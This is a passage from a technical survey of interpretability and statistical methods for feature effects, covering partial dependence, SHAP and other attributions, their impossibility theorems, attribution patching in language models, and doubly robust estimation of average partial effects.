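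They prove that if predictions never exceed $B$ in absolute value, the partial dependence curve can move by at most $2B$ times the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the example it is 0.5, so the limit is 1, while the actual shift is 0.25. The corresponding limit for accumulated local effects depends on the model's steepest slope, so it does not apply to trees, whose predictions jump.

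The model's developer can also mislead on purpose. Xin and colleagues altered models of car insurance claims and criminal reoffending so that their partial dependence curves looked neutral, while almost all predictions for real cases stayed the same and were still discriminatory. This is possible because the curve includes predictions for combinations of features that no real case has. This matters in practice because, under guidance for US state insurance regulators, insurers that set prices with tree-based models are expected to submit plots of each feature's effect.

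Small finite differences at real inputs are much harder to manipulate this way, because the altered predictions lie far from the data. An auditor who can query the model could compute average partial effects and accumulated local effects on a sample of real cases that the developer did not choose, and compare them with the submitted curves. A disagreement would not prove deception, since correlated features can cause one even in a model that no one has manipulated, but it would show the auditor where to investigate further.

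## Gradients and importance scores compared with average effects, from 2017

Many people study how a model uses its features with attribution or importance scores rather than average effects or effect curves. An attribution score describes a feature's part in one prediction, while an importance score ranks its overall influence on the model. Three popular attribution methods, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, date from 2017. People often read attribution and importance scores as partial effects, which can lead them to misjudge both the direction and the size of an effect.

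### Scores for a single prediction

The function $f(x) = 3x_1^2 + x_2$ from the section on finite differences shows how the scores differ. Its features are independent and uniform on $[-1,1]$. At the input $(-0.9, 0.5)$, the prediction is 2.93.

The gradient is the list of derivatives at the input, here $-5.4$ for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. It describes how the prediction responds to a tiny change from the current input. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many copies of the input with random noise added, which smooths out small fluctuations in the model. For this function the noise cancels out in the average, so the scores are again $-5.4$ and 1.

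LIME, from 2016, also makes noisy copies of the input. It fits a linear regression to the model's predictions on them and uses the coefficients as scores. If the noise is normal, the regression slope equals the average slope, by Stoker's identity. So with enough copies and no penalty on the coefficients, LIME and SmoothGrad give the same scores on a smooth function. On a tree they differ, because SmoothGrad averages derivatives that are all zero, while LIME fits a regression whose slopes reflect the jumps in the predictions.

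Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline $x'$, such as an input with every feature at zero. It averages the derivative along the straight line between the two and multiplies by the distance that the feature travels:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of zero, the scores are 2.43 and 0.5, and they add up to the difference between the two predictions. With a baseline of $(-1,-1)$, they are $-0.57$ and 1.5, so changing only the baseline changes the sign of the first score.

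SHAP compares the input with a whole distribution of cases, usually the training data. Let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when the features in the set $S$ have their values from the input and the others come from random cases. The score of feature $j$ is its average contribution as the features join $S$ one at a time, over all possible orders:

$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

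In the example the order makes no difference, and the scores are $3x_1^2 - 1$ and $x_2$. At the chosen input they are 1.43 and 0.5, which add up to 1.93, the difference between the prediction (2.93) and the average prediction (1).

The gradient for $x_1$ is therefore $-5.4$ and its SHAP value is $+1.43$. Both are correct because an $x_1$ of $-0.9$ puts the prediction 1.43 above what a typical $x_1$ would give, but raising $x_1$ slightly from there lowers the prediction. At $x_1 = 0.58$, the SHAP value is zero although the slope is about 3.5. The SHAP value for $x_1$ has the same sign as the slope for exactly half of all inputs.

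### Scores for a whole model

Users average the size of these numbers over many inputs to get a score for the whole model. The mean absolute gradient and the mean squared gradient are the sensitivity measures from the section on finite differences. SHAP software usually ranks features by their mean absolute SHAP value.

Permutation importance works differently, because it needs the outcomes as well as the predictions. The user shuffles one feature's column, so that each case gets a random other case's value, and records how much the squared error rises:

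$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \hat f(X'_j, X_{-j}))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \hat f(X))^2\big].$$

If the outcome equals $f$ exactly, the second term is zero. If the features are also independent, the first term is twice the product of the output's variance and the feature's total Sobol' index.

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Unit | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average partial effect | 0 | 1 | Outcome per unit of the feature | Direction of the effect |
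| Mean absolute gradient | 3 | 1 | Outcome per unit of the feature | None |
| Mean squared gradient | 12 | 1 | The same, squared | None |
| Mean SHAP value | 0 | 0 | Outcome | Positive and negative scores cancel |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.77 | 0.5 | Outcome | None |
| Mean absolute Integrated Gradients, baseline zero | 1 | 0.5 | Outcome | None |
| Permutation importance | 1.6 | 0.67 | Outcome squared | None for direction |

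Every measure of size ranks $x_1$ first, while the average partial effect ranks $x_2$ first because the positive and negative slopes of $x_1$ cancel. Both rankings are correct, and they suit different purposes. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 for everyone raises the mean prediction by 0.1, while raising $x_1$ by the same amount raises it by only 0.03. But someone who wants to predict well and can learn the value of only one feature should choose $x_1$.

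An average partial effect also depends on the feature's units. If $x_2$ ran from $-10$ to 10 and had a coefficient of 0.1, its average partial effect would fall from 1 to 0.1, while its mean absolute SHAP value and permutation importance would not change. These two scores already include how much the feature varies, so users can compare them across features measured in different units, such as kilograms and years. Users can compare average partial effects this way only after choosing comparable steps, such as one standard deviation of each feature.

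Permutation importance also depends on whether the model is right. Suppose the true outcome is $3x_1^2$, but the fitted model is $3x_1^2 + x_2$. Shuffling $x_2$ leaves the expected error unchanged, so its permutation importance is zero, although its average partial effect on the predictions is 1. An auditor relying on permutation importance would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't respond to $x_2$.

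### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

The mismatch between SHAP values and slopes also occurs with other functions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear attribution methods, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can be useless for predicting how a model responds when a feature changes. A method is complete if the scores for an input add up to the model's prediction for that input minus the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

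The theorem concerns a user who sees only the score of feature $j$ at an input and must choose between two descriptions of the model near that input, such as "the prediction rises with this feature" and "it falls". Let $a$ be the lowest probability, across all rising models, that the user's rule gives the correct answer, and let $b$ be the same for falling models. A perfect rule has $a = b = 1$, a coin toss has $a = b = 0.5$, and always answering "rises" gives $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The theorem states that $a + b \le 1$ for any rule, so no rule has a higher sum than guessing.

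The result requires two assumptions. The baseline must include some cases outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that behave as chosen in the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't. In a linear model, the SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, so a user who knows the mean can recover the slope by dividing the SHAP value by that distance.

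Two models of one feature, uniform on $[-1,1]$, show how the proof works. The first is $f_A(x) = x$, and the second, $f_B$, equals $1 + 3x$ below zero and $1 - x$ above it. Both predict 0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and have an average prediction of 0, so by completeness both have a score of 0.5 at that input. But raising $x$ by 0.1 raises the first prediction by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. A rule that uses only the score has the same chance of answering "rises" for both models. If that chance is $q$, the rule is right with probability $q$ for $f_A$ and $1 - q$ for $f_B$, and these add up to 1.

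The general proof follows the same plan. It changes the model only far from the input, until the average prediction produces the desired score. With more than one feature, it uses models that depend on feature $j$ alone, and linearity then reduces the problem to one feature. This construction does not affect the gradient, which depends only on the model's behaviour near the input. For any given model, the gradient describes small enough changes correctly, but how small they must be depends on the model.

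One objection is that the theorem covers the worst case, and models are not trained to fool SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues answer it in two ways. First, they consider the models $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and calculate that a complete and linear score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of them. For example, with $n = 2$ and a baseline split evenly between $-0.8$ and 0.8, the slope is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5, but the score is positive only when $a$ exceeds 2.8, and 31 per cent of models fall between the two. The result requires the baseline to average about zero, a condition missing from the paper's statement. If every baseline case is at 0.9, the signs disagree for under 1 per cent of models.

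### Tests on trained networks

The second answer comes from an experiment on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone) and three image datasets. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each dataset and computed the scores at 20 test inputs per network. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and recorded the actual predictions at 20 points.

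They used the scores to decide whether raising or lowering the feature would give the higher prediction, and to identify the features to which the prediction was unusually sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on others, and on images no method was clearly better than guessing. The results are good evidence about small networks and changes of this size, but weaker evidence about tree models, which the experiment did not include.

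The experiment used 20 queries per feature to find the true effect of changing it. The SHAP values for the tables used 500 sampled sets of features and 100 background cases, so SHAP took more computation but gave worse answers about these effects. Someone who wants to know what happens when a feature changes can change it and query the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many queries a guarantee takes. Suppose the prediction can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect any change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. If the prediction does change by $\varepsilon$ somewhere, it cannot return to its original value at once, so it must differ over a stretch of length $2\varepsilon/L$, unless the change lies at the edge of the range. With $n$ random queries, the chance of detecting it is

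$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n},$$

and the test never raises a false alarm. For $L = 1$, a 5 per cent move and a 1 per cent change in the prediction, five queries detect the change with a probability of 92 per cent. But if ten features may move together in any combination, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the same guarantee takes roughly 20,000 queries. Checking each pixel separately takes about 50, at the price of missing effects that appear only when several pixels change at once.

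### Changing a decision, and ranking similar features

Sometimes the person affected by a prediction wants to know how to change it. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) define a score as recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that the person can make and that improves the decision. They define it as robust if a small change in the input never causes a large change in the score. They prove that, in general, no single attribution method can have both properties.

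Suppose a lender approves applicants if some feature is at most $-1$ or at least 1, and each applicant can change its value by at most 1. An applicant at 0.1 can get approved only by going up, and one at $-0.1$ only by going down. A useful score must be positive for the first and negative for the second, so a score that varies smoothly must be zero somewhere between them, where it gives no direction even though the applicant could get approved by moving. Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. One solution is to report a set of answers, such as "up or down", when several would work.

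An average partial effect does not help these applicants either. It is perfectly stable across inputs because it is the same number for everyone, but an applicant needs the model's predictions for the particular changes they could make.

Another 2026 result concerns features that carry nearly the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches the model it describes, and a stable one does not change when someone retrains the model with a different random seed. Here "complete" means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties, and has nothing to do with the adding-up property of SHAP. (They summarise the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is a mistake,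 since SHAP has both.)

If two features are nearly interchangeable, some equally good models rely more on the first and others more on the second. A faithful ranking must order the features differently for these two kinds of model, while a stable ranking must keep the same order, so no ranking can be both faithful and stable. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had feature rankings that changed when the model was retrained, and for a perfectly symmetrical pair the order flips half the time. Averaging the SHAP values of 25 or more retrained models cuts the flips to below 1 per cent, but truly interchangeable features then tie.

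Average partial effects have the same weakness. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are almost equal and the outcome is their sum. The models $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ predict equally well, but the average partial effect of $x_1$ is 2, 0 and 1 respectively. Raising both features by one unit raises the prediction by 2 in all three models. For near-duplicate features, changing them together is therefore more realistic and gives more stable results than changing one alone.

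### When an attribution score is the right tool

These theorems show that a SHAP or Integrated Gradients score does not determine how the model responds to a change. They do not show that the score is computed incorrectly. If a customer's insurance quote is £120 above the average, someone who wants to divide the £120 among the customer's features needs an adding-up score. An average partial effect cannot do this, because it describes changes and not the distance from a typical case. The division depends on the baseline, so the user has to report it.

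Size measures are also reasonable for choosing which features to study further, as long as near-duplicate features are grouped and nobody takes the scores to show the direction of an effect. A score near zero is weaker evidence that a feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero to have no effect on a trial's result. Dropping each rule and recomputing the result would test this directly.

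### Forward differences and LIME

LIME is the attribution method closest to a forward marginal effect, since both describe how the prediction changes near one input. Scholbeck and colleagues prefer the forward difference because it is computed directly from the model. LIME fits a second model to noisy copies of the input, and its coefficients depend on how widely the copies are spread and on the regression penalty. Repeated runs can also give different answers because the copies are random. A forward difference is the same every time, and its one setting, the size of the change, has a plain meaning, such as "ten years older".

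The one-split tree from the first section shows how much the spread matters. For an input at 0.35, with the split at 0.5, LIME gives a slope of 1.3 when its normal noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.09 when the standard deviation is 0.05. A forward difference is at least as sensitive to its step size. A step of 0.1 leaves the prediction unchanged, while a step of 0.2 changes it by 1, or 5 per unit. But the step is easier to interpret than the spread of the noise, because it is the size of the change in the feature.

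LIME has the advantage of smoothing out a tree's jumps, while a forward difference either crosses a split or doesn't. This advantage mostly disappears over many inputs. With either amount of noise, the LIME slopes average 1 over the whole range, the same as the average forward difference per unit. Scholbeck and colleagues base their comparison on how the two methods work and on earlier studies of LIME's instability, not on a new experiment.

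### Testing whether a feature matters at all

Positive and negative slopes can cancel in an average, so a significance test needs a statistic that avoids this cancellation. *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) uses the mean squared slope $\nu_j$ from the section on finite differences, applied to the regression function. For a smooth function, $\nu_j$ is zero only if the feature has no effect anywhere that data occur.

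The test computes the same average from a trained network. The result is always positive, even for an irrelevant feature, because the network's slopes are never exactly zero, so the user has to know how large it gets by chance. Horel and Giesecke show that when the true value is zero, the statistic's large-sample distribution is a weighted mixture of chi-square distributions. The test does not require refitting, and it takes little extra computation because training a neural network already involves computing gradients.

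The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, where the number of units grows with the sample size. The proof does not extend to the many networks in use today that have several layers. The theory also assumes that the true function and the networks have bounded higher derivatives, which rules out ripples like those of $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ in the first section.

*Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (Mandel and Barnett, 2023) replaces the theory with computation. The test shuffles the feature, retrains the network on the shuffled data, computes the mean squared derivative, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled results that exceed the original. This works for other kinds of network, but it requires retraining for every shuffle. Shuffling also breaks the feature's link with the other features, so the test assumes the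 feature is uncorrelated with them.

They also test whether the slope is constant, because if it is, the average effect describes every case. They simulate a straight-line effect by fitting an additive model in which the feature enters linearly, shuffling its errors, and retraining the network on the resulting outcomes. In simulations with 500 cases, the test wrongly rejected a linear effect 5 per cent of the time, as intended. It detected quadratic and cubic effects every time, an absolute-value effect 94 per cent of the time and a sine wave 86 per cent of the time. Each test used 500 shuffles, so checking five features meant training about 2,500 networks.

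### Gradients and finite changes in language models

On a smooth function, as on a tree, the gradient can be close to zero at a point where a larger change in the input has a large effect. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, illustrate this with the function $\log(1 + e^{z})$, which is nearly flat when $z$ is very negative. Its slope at $z = -5$ is 0.0067, so the tangent line predicts a rise of 0.04 when $z$ increases by 6. The actual rise is 1.31.

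In language models, researchers have measured how often this matters, because they can compare the gradient's prediction with the result of the change itself. They run the model on two similar prompts and replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its output from the other prompt. (An attention head is one of the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another.) The change in a score, such as the log-probability of the correct next word, is the component's effect. This is activation patching, and it takes one run per component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the gradient of the score by the change in each component's output. If $a$ is the component's original output, $\delta$ the change and $M$ the score, the two quantities are

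$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares estimated with measured effects in models of up to nine billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of those effects. The correction adds a term for the curvature of the score, either once or at five points along the change.

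| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, completing a fact | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Gradient errors are large enough to change which components look important. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked seventh by its measured effect but 27th by the gradient, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Most of the error came from how later layers respond to the change, and a correction based only on the curvature at the component itself increased the error.

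Curvature may not explain all of the error. On the tasks about facts, the corrections removed very little of it. Integrated Gradients would be exact with enough steps, but with ten steps its error for facts in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model was still 41 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the gradient alone. Either ten steps were far too few, or something else, such as numerical precision, also contributes.

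*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also notes that the gradient estimate is unreliable wherever the gradient is close to zero, because the score is then small even if the component matters a lot. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that in small language models at the end of training, the gradient estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects, so the resulting ranking was worse than a random one.

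Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that such errors often do not cancel when averaged over many prompts. In a test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error. The gradient's errors on the same components were similar from prompt to prompt, and averaging does not remove errors that always have the same sign.

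Because the error is regular, it can also be corrected. Zhang and colleagues measured the exact effects on some prompts, averaged each component's error there, and added that average to its gradient estimate on new prompts. For attention heads in two models with seven and eight billion parameters, this cut the error of the average effects on factual completion by 75 to 79 per cent. The exact measurements alone gave errors 6 to 15 times as large as the corrected ones, because there were too few measurements. The researchers estimate that the correction saves more computation than it uses within a few thousand prompts.

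The effect of changing a model's internal state can differ from the effect of changing its prompt, even when the first is measured exactly. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 601 reworded questions and copied one internal state of Qwen3-32B from the reworded version into the original. This changed the model's margin for the correct answer by 0.90 on average, ignoring sign. The gradient's estimate of this change was off by 0.175, or about a fifth, and integrating the gradient along the path between the two states reduced the error to 0.130. But the effect of copying the state differed from the effect of rewording the question by 0.39 on average. Measuring the effect of rewording therefore requires rewording the prompt and running the model again, as the experiments on prompt edits in a later section do.

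## Correcting the bias of machine-learned regressions, from 2018

Stoker and his successors estimated average slopes from the density of the features, without fitting a regression. Boosted trees and neural networks can now fit very accurate regressions, so one can estimate the average partial effect of the regression function more directly by averaging the fitted model's slopes. This is the plug-in estimate from the first section, and it is usually biased, even when the model predicts well.

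### Why accurate models give biased averages

Training reduces a model's prediction error, which depends on the model's slopes only indirectly. The slope errors of the first section's rippled model, $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, mostly average out. Systematic flattening distorts the average slope more. Most learning methods cause it by shrinking their predictions towards the average outcome, for example through penalties or early stopping, to avoid fitting noise.

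Suppose the feature is standard normal, the regression function is $f(x) = x$, the noise in the outcome has variance 1, and there are 10,000 cases. A flexible method shrinks its predictions and returns $0.9x$. Its expected squared error on new cases is 1.01, compared with 1 for the true function, so an accuracy test would barely show the difference. But its average slope is 0.9 instead of 1, a bias ten times the 0.01 standard error of an efficient estimator. Worse, the slope is 0.9 at every case, so a confidence interval computed from the spread of the slopes, like the one for the Boston tracts in the first section, would have zero width.

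Stoker's integration by parts gives the bias in general. Write $X$ for the feature of interest, $Z$ for the others, a prime for the derivative in $X$, $s$ for the score function and $\theta = \mathbb{E}[f'(X,Z)]$ for the target. Applying the identity to the model's error $\hat f - f$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat f'(X,Z)] - \theta = -\mathbb{E}\big[s(X,Z)\,\{\hat f(X,Z) - f(X,Z)\}\big].$$

The bias is the average of the model's prediction error times minus the score. For the shrunken model, the error is $-0.1x$ and the score is $-x$, so the bias is $-0.1$. *A Riesz Representer Perspective on Targeted Learning* (Balkus, Testa and Hejazi, 2026) gives a general form of the formula that also covers the effect of switching a yes/no feature.

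The bias therefore can't exceed the root-mean-squared prediction error times the root-mean-squared score. For the rippled model and a standard normal feature, that limit is about 0.007, although single slopes are off by as much as 10. Averaging helps a great deal, but not enough, because the prediction error of a flexible method typically falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. If it falls like $n^{-1/4}$, it is about 0.1 with 10,000 cases and 0.03 with a million, while the standard error falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The bias could then grow from 10 to more than 30 standard errors, so the confidence interval would be more misleading with more data.

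### Adding back the residuals

The bias formula contains the unknown $f$, but only inside an average, and the observed outcome $Y$ can stand in for $f(X,Z)$ there. Subtracting the bias from the plug-in average gives

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat f'(X,Z) - s(X,Z)\,\{Y - \hat f(X,Z)\}\big].$$

The added term uses the residuals, which are the outcomes minus the model's predictions. For a normal feature, the negative of the score is positive above the mean and negative below it. If the residuals tend to be positive at high values of the feature and negative at low values, the model is too flat, and the term raises the estimate. In the example, the residual is $0.1x$ plus noise, so the term averages $0.1$ and the total is 1.

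In practice the score also needs estimating. With an estimated score $\hat s$, the doubly robust estimate from $n$ cases is

$$\hat\theta = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\hat f'(x_i,z_i) - \hat s(x_i,z_i)\,\{y_i - \hat f(x_i,z_i)\}\Big].$$

If $\hat f$ and $\hat s$ are fixed functions, applying Stoker's identity once more gives the bias that remains:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] - \theta = \mathbb{E}\big[\{s(X,Z) - \hat s(X,Z)\}\,\{f(X,Z) - \hat f(X,Z)\}\big].$$

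This is a product of two errors, so it is zero if either function is exactly right. If the regression is right, the residuals are pure noise and any weighting of them averages to zero. If the score is right, any smooth regression works, even $\hat f = 0$, which reduces the formula to Stoker's identity. Neither function will be exactly right, but the formula still helps when both are moderately wrong. For example, if $\hat f = 0.9x$ and $\hat s = -0.8x$, errors of 10 and 20 per cent leave a bias of only 2 per cent.

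Klyne and Shah build on double machine learning, a family of such corrections named after a 2018 paper by Victor Chernozhukov and six co-authors. They prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, and that its variance reaches the efficiency bound, if the product of the two mean squared errors falls faster than $1/n$. The estimated slopes and score must also converge to the truth, however slowly. If the two errors shrink at the same rate, each root-mean-squared error only has to fall faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 for 10,000 cases. An uncorrected estimate would need it to fall faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which is 0.01. The standard error is the standard deviation of the $n$ terms in the sum, divided by $\sqrt n$.

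That is still a demanding requirement. For a regression on ten features with no special structure, standard results guarantee an error below $n^{-1/4}$ only if the true function has more than about five derivatives. A regression that converges faster can make up for a score estimate that converges more slowly, and vice versa.

### Fitting on one part of the data, averaging on another

Using the same cases to fit the two functions and to average the formula can weaken the correction. A model that has memorised its training cases has residuals of zero on them, so the correction would be zero and the whole plug-in bias would remain. Milder overfitting would shrink the residuals and leave part of the bias.

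Cross-fitting avoids this. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts, fits $\hat f$ and $\hat s$ on four of them and evaluates the formula only on the fifth. Each part is held out once, and the estimate is the average over all $n$ cases. Given the other four parts, the two functions are fixed, as the product formula assumes.

### Smoothing any regression

Two obstacles remain. The formula needs the slope $\hat f'$, which a tree does not have in any useful sense, and it needs the score given all the other features, which becomes extremely hard to estimate as their number grows. Klyne and Shah overcome both with ordinary regressions, which can be of any type. Their procedure has five steps:

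1. Divide the data into five parts, and train a regression $\tilde f$ of the outcome on all the features, using four of them.
2. Smooth $\tilde f$ along the feature of interest, to get a differentiable model $\hat f$.
3. Regress the feature of interest on the other features, to get its expected value and its spread for each case.
4. Estimate the score of the scaled residuals from that regression, which is a problem in one dimension.
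5. Evaluate the doubly robust formula on the fifth part, repeat for the other parts and average.

A tree with one split shows why step 2 matters. Let $f(x) = x$ with a standard normal feature, and let the tree split at 0 and predict the mean outcome on each side, about $-0.8$ and $0.8$. The tree's derivative is 0 everywhere except at the split, where it doesn't exist. Even with the exact score, the correction term averages 0.36, so the estimate is 0.36 instead of the true value of 1. The estimate misses the contribution of the jump between the two predictions, because Stoker's identity fails for a function that jumps. Smoothing the tree slightly turns the jump into a steep slope, which contributes the remaining 0.64.

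The smoothed model is the average prediction over normal noise in the feature of interest, and its slope has a similar form:

$$\hat f(x,z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde f(x + hW,\, z)\big], \qquad \hat f'(x,z) = \frac1h\,\mathbb{E}\big[W\,\tilde f(x + hW,\, z)\big],$$

where $W$ is standard normal and the bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the noise. Both formulas need only queries to the original model. Random draws of $W$ give unstable slopes, so Klyne and Shah use 101 evenly spaced values of $W$, weighted by the normal density. The slope is what LIME would report for one feature with normal noise and no penalty.

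To choose the bandwidth, they compare the cross-validated prediction errors of several candidates, including no smoothing. To smooth as much as possible without losing accuracy, they take the largest bandwidth whose error is within two standard errors of the best. The smoothing takes little time compared with training the models.

Their theorem allows a wide range of bandwidths. If the squared error of the original regression falls like $n^{-\alpha}$, any bandwidth $h$ proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$ works, as long as $\alpha/4 \le \gamma < \alpha/2$. The lower limit is needed because smoothing shifts the true curve by an amount proportional to $h^2$, so too wide a bandwidth makes the predictions inaccurate. The upper limit is needed because differentiating divides the regression's errors by roughly $h$, so too narrow a bandwidth makes the slopes inaccurate. If the squared error falls faster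 than $n^{-1/2}$, $\gamma = 1/4$ always lies in the range.

The theorem assumes that the regression's error is bounded everywhere, that $f$ does not bend too sharply in the feature of interest, and that the slope of the score is bounded. The last condition excludes features whose density ends abruptly or has thinner tails than the normal. Klyne and Shah think it is stronger than necessary, since the efficiency bound can be finite without it.

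### The step size for a fitted model

Someone who uses finite differences instead of smoothing faces the same dilemma. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-ANOVA*, worked out the answer for a method that approximates a black-box model by a sum of simpler functions. Suppose the fitted model is within $\delta$ of the regression function everywhere, and the regression function's second derivative never exceeds $L$ in size. A central difference between the points $x - h/2$ and $x + h/2$, divided by $h$, then misses the true slope by at most

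$$\frac{Lh}{2} + \frac{2\delta}{h}.$$

The curvature of $f$ causes the first term, and the fitted model's errors at the two points cause the second. The sum is smallest at $h = 2\sqrt{\delta/L}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{\delta L}$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, the best step is 0.2 and the slope is off by at most 0.2. The exact derivative of the rippled model, which also has $\delta = 0.01$, is off by up to 10.

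Choi and colleagues write $\psi$ for the rate at which the squared worst-case error falls, which makes the step proportional to $\psi^{1/4}$. This corresponds to the widest bandwidth that Klyne and Shah allow, although they measure average error rather than worst-case error. The bound is conservative if $f$ has a bounded third derivative, because the curvature error of a central difference then falls like $h^2$ and a somewhat wider step gives a better guarantee.

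Under the rule, the step shrinks as the model improves, but its size depends on $\delta$ and $L$, which are unknown in real problems. Choi and colleagues chose a step of 0.1 by trial and error, for features rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On a dataset of abalone ages, steps between 0.05 and 0.20 gave mean squared errors between 0.382 and 0.399, so the choice of step in this range had little effect on the accuracy of their simplified model's predictions. These errors don't measure the accuracy of the slopes.

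The step size matters less for an average partial effect than for a single slope, at least on a smooth model, because most of the errors that a short step magnifies cancel in the average. On a tree, a very short step still has the sampling problem described in the first section.

### One residual instead of a full density

For the score, Klyne and Shah assume a location–scale model,

$$X = m(Z) + \sigma(Z)\,\varepsilon,$$

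in which the other features determine the mean $m$ and the spread $\sigma$ of the feature of interest, and the scaled residual $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution for everyone. If $X$ is income and $Z$ contains age and education, older graduates may have higher and more variable incomes, but the shape of the distribution around the mean must be the same at every age. The score is then

$$s(x,z) = \frac{1}{\sigma(z)}\;s_\varepsilon\!\left(\frac{x - m(z)}{\sigma(z)}\right),$$

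where $s_\varepsilon$ is the score of a single variable. Any regression method can estimate $m$ and $\sigma$, and for $s_\varepsilon$ they use a smoothing spline, a flexible curve with a penalty on roughness.

If $\varepsilon$ is normal, minus the score is $(x - m(z))/\sigma(z)^2$. If $\sigma(z)$ is also constant, the correction term is the slope from an ordinary regression of the part of $Y$ that $\hat f$ does not explain on the part of $X$ that the other features do not explain.

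Klyne and Shah prove that the squared error of the estimated score is at most a constant times the sum of the squared errors for $m$, for $\sigma$ and for the one-dimensional score. This was not obvious, because a score involves division by a density, so small errors in $m$ and $\sigma$ could have had large effects. But when the slope of the score is bounded, the density can't change much over a short distance, so slightly shifted residuals have nearly the right score. The proof requires the spread to stay away from zero. If the spread varies, the residuals' tails must also be no heavier than a normal distribution's, but if it is constant, they can be arbitrarily heavy.

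With a very large sample, even a slight departure from the location–scale model that the method assumes could bias the estimate by more than the standard error. Klyne and Shah suggest dividing the cases into regions and fitting a separate residual score in each, but they do not test this. The one-dimensional score also has to be estimated, and its squared error falls only like $n^{-2/5}$ in the worst case that Wibisono and colleagues studied. The squared error of the regression would then have to fall faster than $n^{-3/5}$ to keep the product below $1/n$.

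### A limit on every test

Suppose a test for a zero average partial effect raises a false alarm in at most 5 per cent of samples, whatever process generated the data. Klyne and Shah point out that if the other features are continuous, the test also detects a real effect in at most 5 per cent of samples, so it is no better than reporting an effect at random 5 per cent of the time.

This follows from a 2020 theorem by Shah and Jonas Peters about conditional independence. If the outcome does not depend on $X$ once $Z$ is known, the average partial effect is zero. A test that is valid whenever the effect is zero must therefore be valid in all of these cases, and by their theorem no such test has any power. Roughly, a continuous feature has endless decimal places, and the distant ones could contain a nearly exact copy of $X$. The outcome might depend on that copy instead of $X$ itself, and no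 finite dataset could show the difference.

Every useful test or confidence interval therefore relies on assumptions that exclude such cases. Klyne and Shah's theorem excludes them by requiring accurate estimates of $f$ and the score, since no regression would find the copy hidden in the decimals. Their guarantee is also uniform, meaning that the same sample size is enough for a given accuracy for every allowed distribution. Under a weaker, pointwise guarantee, the interval would eventually work for each distribution, but the sample size needed could depend on the distribution and have no upper limit.

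### Coverage in 18 settings

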